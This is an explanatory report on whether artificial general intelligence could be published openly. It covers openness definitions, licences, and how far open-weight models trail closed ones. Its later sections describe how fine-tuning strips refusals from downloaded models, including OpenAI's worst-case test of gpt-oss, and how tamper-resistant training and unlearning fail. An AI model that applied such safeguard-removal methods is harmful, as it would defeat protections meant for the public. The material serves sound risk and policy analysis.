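# Could artificial general intelligence be released openly and without restriction? Feasibility, timing and openness policy

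## What would it mean to release AGI openly and without restriction?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several AI companies say they aim to build one. Some keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish theirs as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Releasing AGI openly and without restriction would mean publishing its files on terms that let anyone run, change and share them for any purpose.

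Whether AGI could be released openly and without restriction depends on technology, money and law, and on how the terms are defined. People use "open", "unrestricted" and "AGI" in several senses, and under the weakest definitions of all three, such a release has already happened.

### Weights, training and running a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised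 chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then shape the model for use in smaller rounds of post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They also teach it to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, requires the weights, some code and enough hardware, but not the training data or the months of computing used to train it. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the result of the whole investment, and can also train the model further (fine-tuning) at a small part of the original cost.

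A model is only one part of an AI product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests and answers. These filters are separate from the model's weights, so a person who downloads a model decides whether to install any.

### From a closed service to open source

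There are several steps between a secret model and a fully public one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access. Bengio and colleagues use seven. Gated download, where the developer approves each recipient, is an eighth.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Google's Flamingo |
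| Hosted service | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Gated download | Obtain the weights after the developer's approval | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Open weights | Download the weights and run them on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 |
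| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Inspect how the developer built the model, within the licence's limits | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Use, study, change, rebuild and share the model | OLMo |

The developer loses the most control when it releases the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that until then it can update its safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the model down. After a public download it can do none of this. If the download is gated, the developer can still choose who gets the weights, but only as long as every recipient keeps the files private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) accordingly counts a release among those loosely called open source only if anyone can download the model.

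That loose usage causes much of the confusion. Most publicly downloadable models come without their training data and training code, so the accurate term for them is "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

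Training data was the hard part of defining open-source AI. Some critics hold that nobody can properly study or reproduce a model without all of its training data. The Open Source Initiative replies, on the question-and-answer page of *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that developers often cannot lawfully share data they may lawfully train on, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition therefore lets developers withhold such data if they describe it in detail. Even with this allowance, Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed when volunteers tested them against the definition, because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. OLMo, Pythia and three other models passed.

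The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, grades openness instead of passing or failing it. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) sorts 17 components into three cumulative classes:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, evaluation results and documentation, including a technical report and summary descriptions of the model and its data.
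- Class II, Open Tooling Model, adds the code for training, testing and running the model, the evaluation data, and supporting software.
- Class I, Open Science Model, adds the datasets themselves, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

Every class requires the weights to carry an open licence, which the specification defines as one that allows unrestricted use, study, modification and redistribution for any purpose. A release can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a release with weights and good documentation under an open licence, but no training code, reaches Class III but fails the Open Source Initiative's test. Weights released without documentation fail both.

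Neither standard has settled the vocabulary. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the Open Source AI Definition did not gain support and that component-by-component approaches are probably better. Governments have drawn on both approaches. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding *Vision on AI openness* with four labels. "Weights Available AI" covers downloadable models whose licence restricts use. "Open Weights AI" covers models whose weights and running code have an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and training data, but accepts a detailed description of any data the developer cannot share. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires all the training data. According to Open Source Initiative staff, who helped to draft the text, the "Open Source AI" label broadly follows their own definition but is stricter about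 withholding data.

By these labels, true open source is rare. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports a May 2026 count by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. Of 40 models that were not closed, half were Open Weights AI, half were Weights Available AI, and none was open source. His figures cover only the models he surveyed, and exceptions do exist, including OLMo and the other models that passed the earlier test.

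Open Weights AI is the label that matters most for the release of AGI. Training data and code let outsiders audit and rebuild a model, but people can run, adapt and redistribute it without them, and those abilities bring most of the benefit and most of the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also singles out the weights, because access to them is the key to repurposing a model. An AGI could therefore be free for anyone to use without being fully open source, and its users might know little about what went into it.

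### What "without restriction" covers

Restrictions on a downloadable model come from its licence, its training and control over who gets the files. A developer can loosen any one of these and keep the others.

Licences vary widely. According to TechTarget, Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial use above certain user numbers and contains geographic and use-case limits. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its early releases and later moved to the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence. Apache 2.0, another common software licence, also allows any use, with minor conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. It is less clear what restrictive licences achieve in practice. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited it. The legal basis for such licences is also in doubt. They normally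 rest on copyright, but Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is basically data, with no copyrightable work in it. The Open Source Initiative leaves the question to future courts. If Dolan is right, a licence that forbids military use may bind fewer people than its wording suggests.

A permissive licence does not determine how a model behaves. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model may still decline them when the user has every legal right to ask. The Open Source Initiative's second and third freedoms apply here, since the right to modify a system expressly includes changing its output. A licence that forbade users to remove the developer's safeguards would therefore not meet the Initiative's definition. In practice, users can remove the safeguards from most current models.

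Some developers go further and filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge instead of being trained not to share it. This complicates the idea of an unrestricted AGI, because a model trained on little virology has no rule for users to break but may fall short of professional ability in that field. Most people would still call a system general if it lacked one narrow topic, but not if it lacked whole disciplines.

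A developer can control access to the files through an application process, a bar on certain countries, or a staged release, in which it gives access to growing groups of users and runs checks between the steps. A staged release can end in full publication or stop before it. Hardware also limits who benefits, though the developer doesn't impose that limit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. If an AGI needed a data centre, few people could use it at first, but the release would still be unrestricted because everyone would have permission to use it.

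### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model later, but it cannot take back a model it has already released openly. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. Their view carries some weight because their framework is joint work between Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

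The cause is that files can be copied. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who has saved the weights can run them offline or post them elsewhere. Copying also makes flaws harder to fix. The provider of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user by updating the service, but the publisher of an open model can only issue a new version, and anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep using it.

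Waiting is therefore valuable in itself because it preserves the choice while evidence comes in, although researchers, small companies and poorer countries go without the model in the meantime. It preserves the choice only if the model's weights stay secure, since a stolen model could not be recalled even though nobody had decided to release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

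The asymmetry also affects any forecast. One release by any developer makes the answer "yes" permanently, so the answer can be "never" only if every developer that ever has such a system chooses not to release it or is prevented from doing so.

### Which AGI?

The word "AGI" covers systems so different that a single answer for all of them would mislead.

In its weakest sense, "AGI" means only general-purpose AI, which is the sense the law uses, and AI of this kind has already been released without restriction. The European Union's AI Act applies the term "general-purpose" to models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whether or not they match people at those tasks. Developers have released many such models openly. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019,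 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download them, use them commercially, retrain them and redistribute the result. OpenAI trained the models to refuse some requests, but the licence does not require users to keep that training in place.

Professional-level AGI is a more demanding idea. It means a system that matches professionals such as accountants, programmers, lawyers and analysts across most non-physical work, including long assignments with messy instructions. Examination scores cannot establish that a system meets this standard. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often overstate a system's practical usefulness.

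Research-level AGI is a system that can carry out AI research by itself, from choosing the question to building the improved model, or one that surpasses people in every field. One of these abilities could arrive before the other. Openly releasing a system with either could have much greater consequences than releasing one that can only do office work competently, because people who downloaded it might use it to build a stronger system or to do things no human expert can.

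Some commentators already call current systems AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did so as early as 2023, mainly because that year's language models could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, dispute the label, citing unreliable reasoning. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI rather than what the systems can do. Breadth is enough for general-purpose AI, but professional-level AGI requires dependable work.

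### Four conditions

For an unrestricted release of AGI to happen, on any of these meanings, four things must be true at once:

1. Such a system exists.
2. A developer that is willing to publish it has it.
3. The law and the authorities allow that developer to publish.
4. No restriction that matters remains on the published model.

Whether the system exists and whether a willing publisher has it are separate conditions, because the companies with the strongest models may be the least inclined to give them away. In that case, the date depends on how quickly a more open developer catches up. For the last condition, a restriction counts only if it actually stops people from running, changing or passing on the model. A prohibition that nobody can enforce, or a safeguard that users can easily remove, does not count.

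OpenAI's gpt-oss models met all four conditions for general-purpose AI. For the stronger meanings, any of the conditions could fail, and all four together can be unlikely even if each is likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that those before it held, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the real probabilities would rise and fall together, because a system that could do AI research unaided would give its developer more reason to hesitate, and governments more reason to intervene, than one that could only keep accounts. Release becomes more likely the longer such systems exist, because more developers are likely to have one and only one of them needs to publish.

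## How far do open models trail the strongest closed ones?

If the companies with the strongest models keep them closed, an open AGI has to come from a developer that catches up. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months. The range is wide because evaluators test different skills and disagree about what counts as catching up.

### How to measure a lag

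*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given score and the release of an open model that matches it. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one number. In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. This 3.4-month lag does not reflect the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had already scored 60.

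*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, measures the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed models were not significantly better. It then averaged the daily lags, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The average was four months, compared with the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

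The estimated lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled test results and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six.

For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. On best estimates, K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but was still below the level Gemini had reached five months earlier. However, K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159 and overlaps heavily with Gemini's, so the two could count as level under a lenient test, which would make the measured lag shorter.

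Epoch also measured the gap in points, and it averaged 8 (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so closed developers recently needed about twice the reported lag to improve by that much. Some of the difference comes from the lenient test. The rest arises because the lag is measured back to when closed models were as good as open ones are now. Forecasting an open AGI requires estimating how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, which depends on how fast open models improve from here.

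### Readings for the 2026 models

Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares Chinese and American models across a suite of benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag in hacking ability alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and from simulated networks that a model must break into unaided. The main network involves a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

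Press reports and shorter analyses cover the models that followed. Chen (2026), *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, reports Artificial Analysis's view that Kimi K3 performed comparably to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's running collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October reading for GLM-5.3 on a separate index of cyber skills.

| Open-weight model (2026) | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
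|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | General suite, CAISI | Not a single model | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General assessment, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
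| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis evaluation, Chen | GPT-5.5 | About 3 months, by release dates |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Cyber index, Epoch AI | Not a single model | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2's lag ranges from 3.4 to nearly 7 months depending on the test, so the choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. In AISI's results, the lag is longer on the long network attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may fail either because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan, though both weaknesses are relevant to a forecast about AGI.

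AISI also found that the cyber lag had narrowed. It had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result. It also does not treat the result as a prediction that open models will match the jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

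Kimi K3 compared better with the leading closed models in early reports than in a later cyber test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. The evaluator Vals AI ranked it second overall. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI gives K3's cyber score a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because the score rests on this one benchmark.

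Assessments of GLM-5.3 followed a similar pattern. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) presented it as close to the American frontier. Two months later, Epoch put it six to seven months behind.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company published the weights on 5 November. The most useful independent result comes from Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' long assignments by whether the user confirms success, complains or has to correct the model. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Thirteenth place suggests that the gap has not closed, although a rank cannot be converted into months.

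In the benchmark table that ITHome prints, which includes Moonshot's internal tests, the gap between K3.1 Pro and the closed models varies widely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. It trails Astra by 39.4 to 65.8 on HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 74.7 to 100 on ExploitBench. Someone citing a single row could therefore report either that open models had caught up or that they were far behind.

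The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* cited the two releases as evidence of a narrowing gap. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested Mistral's model more narrowly, on defensive security work such as writing rules to detect attacks. Mistral Large 4 got a perfect score on one stage, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The typical open-weight model beat the typical closed one on that stage by 0.92 to 0.80 under the benchmark's original scoring method, but lost by 0.84 to 0.96 under the paper's revised method. The best models in each group differed by no more than 0.04 on any measure, which is too little to rank them.

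### Why the true gap may be larger or smaller

Epoch says its own estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. This is plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Training a model on the kinds of problems in a test isn't cheating, but the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. PYMNTS reports that Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of the test.

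The other reason is that closed developers don't always release their most capable models, and Epoch can only include models with enough public results. Every published lag is therefore relative to the strongest closed model that has been measured. If a company uses a system internally for five months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after the release is nine months behind.

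Other errors go in the opposite direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also ran them through outside hosting companies, and a fault in a host's setup can lower a model's score.

The gap also depends on price. AISI allowed each model the same amount of text per attempt, regardless of cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A user with a fixed budget could give the cheaper model many more attempts, which would narrow the gap on problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise. It would help less where successful attempts are hard to identify.

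The published figures seem more likely to understate the gap than to overstate it, at least for general ability. CAISI's estimates of six and eight months are longer than Epoch's four. On a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture, Epoch found open models about seven months behind, while the best score by any model had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

### How open developers keep up

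Developers who trail the leaders can learn from published methods. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but did not publish how it trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Epoch concluded that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Any developer could then start from DeepSeek's method. Even without a paper, knowing that an approach works lets a developer skip many of the experiments that failed.

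Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less computing over time. Researchers measure this computing in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored higher on the ECI with about a sixth of that. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months after it and scored about the same with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one eighty-sixth as much.

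That ratio may exaggerate the saving. Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, and GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with far less computing, so xAI's training run was probably inefficient. But even a saving a tenth as large would explain much of how companies with fewer chips stay within months of the frontier.

Some of the recent gains needed no new pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and owes every gain to post-training. Moonshot likewise built K3.1 Pro on K3, mainly with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns good results. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert asks how a model as small as GLM-5.3 can match the leading public American models, and his simplest explanation is that Z.ai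 is very good at this work.

Others suspect distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only an ordinary account with the stronger model's provider, not the model's weights. Companies commonly and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones, but closed developers generally forbid customers to use the method to build a competitor.

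In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its claim. Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't establish how much of the models' ability came from copying.

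The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain K3's weak result on ExploitBench. This could be because a model trained on a stronger model's answers sees few exploits if the stronger model refuses to write them. Distillation would then produce models that come close to the original in everyday coding and conversation but fall short where the original's developer has blocked access. The evidence for K3 is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into cyber skills.

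If open models catch up mainly through distillation, they can approach only the systems that closed developers put on the market. That would matter for AGI, because a closed developer can stop selling access to a model but cannot withdraw a published method.

### What could widen the gap

The followers' obvious weakness is computing power. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model and one of the largest Chinese training runs, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 33 times less. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, about 50 times less than Grok 4. The true gap may be larger, because Epoch has no estimates for many of the leading closed models of 2026.

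The gap may also have shrunk since, as these figures predate Kimi K3. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. If Moonshot trained a model with that many active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible number, the run would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice DeepSeek V4 Pro's total but still a small fraction of Grok 4's.

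A gap of this size has so far left the followers months behind, not years, but it may matter more later. OpenAI and Google can use any efficiency gain that DeepSeek publishes, and they can apply it with many times the hardware. Reinforcement learning also takes more computing power as the practice tasks get longer, so a model needs far more of it to learn from a week-long assignment than from a ten-minute puzzle. Professional-level AGI, which has to handle long and messy assignments, may well require this kind of training. However, a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's exploratory runs, which can use up much of the leader's advantage.

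AI systems that speed up AI research pose a different threat. Chen notes that the leading laboratories are trying to build systems that can improve themselves. If a closed developer's best model doubled the pace of its research, and the developer kept that model for internal use, its competitors would have to work with weaker tools. They would fall further behind, and so have relatively weaker tools again the following year.

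Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier advanced at about 12 points a year on the ECI. If open and closed developers both keep that pace and start 8 points apart, open models stay about eight months behind. If closed developers double their pace and open developers do not, the gap grows to 20 points after a year. Open models would then need about another 20 months to reach the level closed models had attained by then.

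This argument assumes that the benefit stays inside one company, but it may not. Open developers can also use AI in their research, either their own models or closed ones they rent. Ideas spread through papers and through staff who change jobs. Chips also limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, even if its AI proposes ten times as many. However, closed developers have an advantage here because they already own more chips. The published lags do not yet show a runaway lead. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four between its two studies, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell.

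### A lag at the level of AGI

For professional-level AGI, the most relevant measurements come from broad benchmark suites and long tasks, and they cluster around a lag of six to eight months. The real gap may be larger, because benchmarks are least informative about dependability over long assignments. A reasonable working estimate is six to twelve months from the day such a system goes on sale, provided that closed developers keep selling their best systems and the nature of progress doesn't change. If the developer first keeps the system private for a year, the gap between the first AGI and the open version grows by a year, and perhaps by more, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use.

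The same estimate does not carry over to research-level AGI. A system that can do AI research unaided might let its owner pull further ahead, and an owner who saw that advantage would have good reason not to rent the system out. Open models could then trail by years. The lag could also stay short if the decisive step is a cheap training method that a paper or a departing employee could pass on, as DeepSeek did for reasoning models. Measurements of today's models cannot distinguish between these cases.

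## Could any restriction hold once the weights are public?

A developer that publishes an AGI may still want to limit what people do with it. It could restrict uses in the licence, approve each person who downloads the weights, train the model to refuse some requests, leave dangerous knowledge out of it, or rely on the cost of hardware to limit who can run it. Few of these limits would stop someone who already has the weights and ignores the developer's wishes. Leaving knowledge out lasts longest, but in experiments so far even that has taken little effort to reverse.

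### Licences and approved downloads

A licence binds people whom the developer can find and sue. A permissive licence such as MIT gives the developer almost nothing to enforce. Meta's Llama licences are stricter. They forbid a list of uses, including military ones, and a company must ask Meta for separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

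The limit on company size is fairly easy to enforce, because only a handful of companies are that big and Meta knows who they are. The list of forbidden uses is much harder to enforce, because Meta has no record of what people do with a model on their own machines. It would have to discover a violation, identify who was responsible, find a court with power over them and persuade it that the licence is valid. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the alleged Chinese military use of Llama that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms.

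Tse and colleagues report that modified models uploaded to hosting platforms do not reliably keep the use restrictions in the original licence, so the next user may never see them. A developer can try to trace copies by hiding a mark in the weights or by working out which model a variant descends from. People can defeat both methods with some effort, but the methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

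Approving each recipient works only until one of them leaks the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that they stayed private for that year would be about 95 per cent with ten recipients, but below 1 per cent with a thousand. These figures are only illustrative, but approval seems to suit a small circle of secure laboratories rather than a release to the world's researchers.

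### Refusals and OpenAI's worst-case test

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes far less computing than pre-training, and so does removing those refusals through further training, or fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards durable and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid them. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes them.

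Once one person has removed an open-weight model's safeguards and published the result, anyone who can download the original can download the modified version instead. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

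OpenAI expected this and tested for it before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They used OpenAI's own training methods and played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

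Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0 per cent, and could do so without lowering its general ability. The researchers also trained the model to do as well as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

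| Area | Result after further training |
|---|---|
| Biology, four OpenAI tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Biology, four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking competitions, professional level | A slight gain, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, for gpt-oss or o3 |

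According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk (the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools) to be small, because other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

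The model's refusals had not survived, so OpenAI's reassurance rested on its limited ability. That argument would not work for an AGI. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the model's hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. A professional-level AGI would not have these weaknesses, since they would prevent it from completing long assignments. The study also left out self-improvement, one of the risks OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was nowhere near the High level for that risk. It would be among the main concerns for a research-level AGI.

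OpenAI had an interest in finding that it could release the model. A better-equipped attacker might also get more capability out of it, since the researchers say their training sets were small and their tools simple. But they did not give the rival open models the same further training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's risk relative to theirs.

On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score. Researchers call this kind of difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them a safety gap. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. A likely explanation is that larger models are more able to give harmful answers, but refusals keep those answers rare at every size. If so, tests of a model as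 released will become a worse guide to what people can do with it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the model to make the simulated attack less effective. Ideally, removing the safeguard would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

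Tamirisa and colleagues developed the best-known version, TAR, in 2024, and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. This was progress, since other safeguards added after pre-training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen. But *Deep Ignorance* cites later studies by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The Che study shares some authors with *Deep Ignorance*, but the Qi study came from a separate group.

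With this method, developers can train a model only against the attacks they think of, and the defence is fixed on the day of publication. Attackers can study it, choose an attack it doesn't cover and try as often as they like without anyone noticing. So a safeguard can do well in its developer's tests and fail soon after release. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make reviewers think a safeguard is more durable than it is.

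Unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has had similar problems. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Training a finished model seems mostly to change how it uses its knowledge while leaving that knowledge in the weights, so more training can bring it back.

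### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can avoid that problem by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and a small language model then checked them. This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. A stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pre-training data.

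The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. On a version of the test without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

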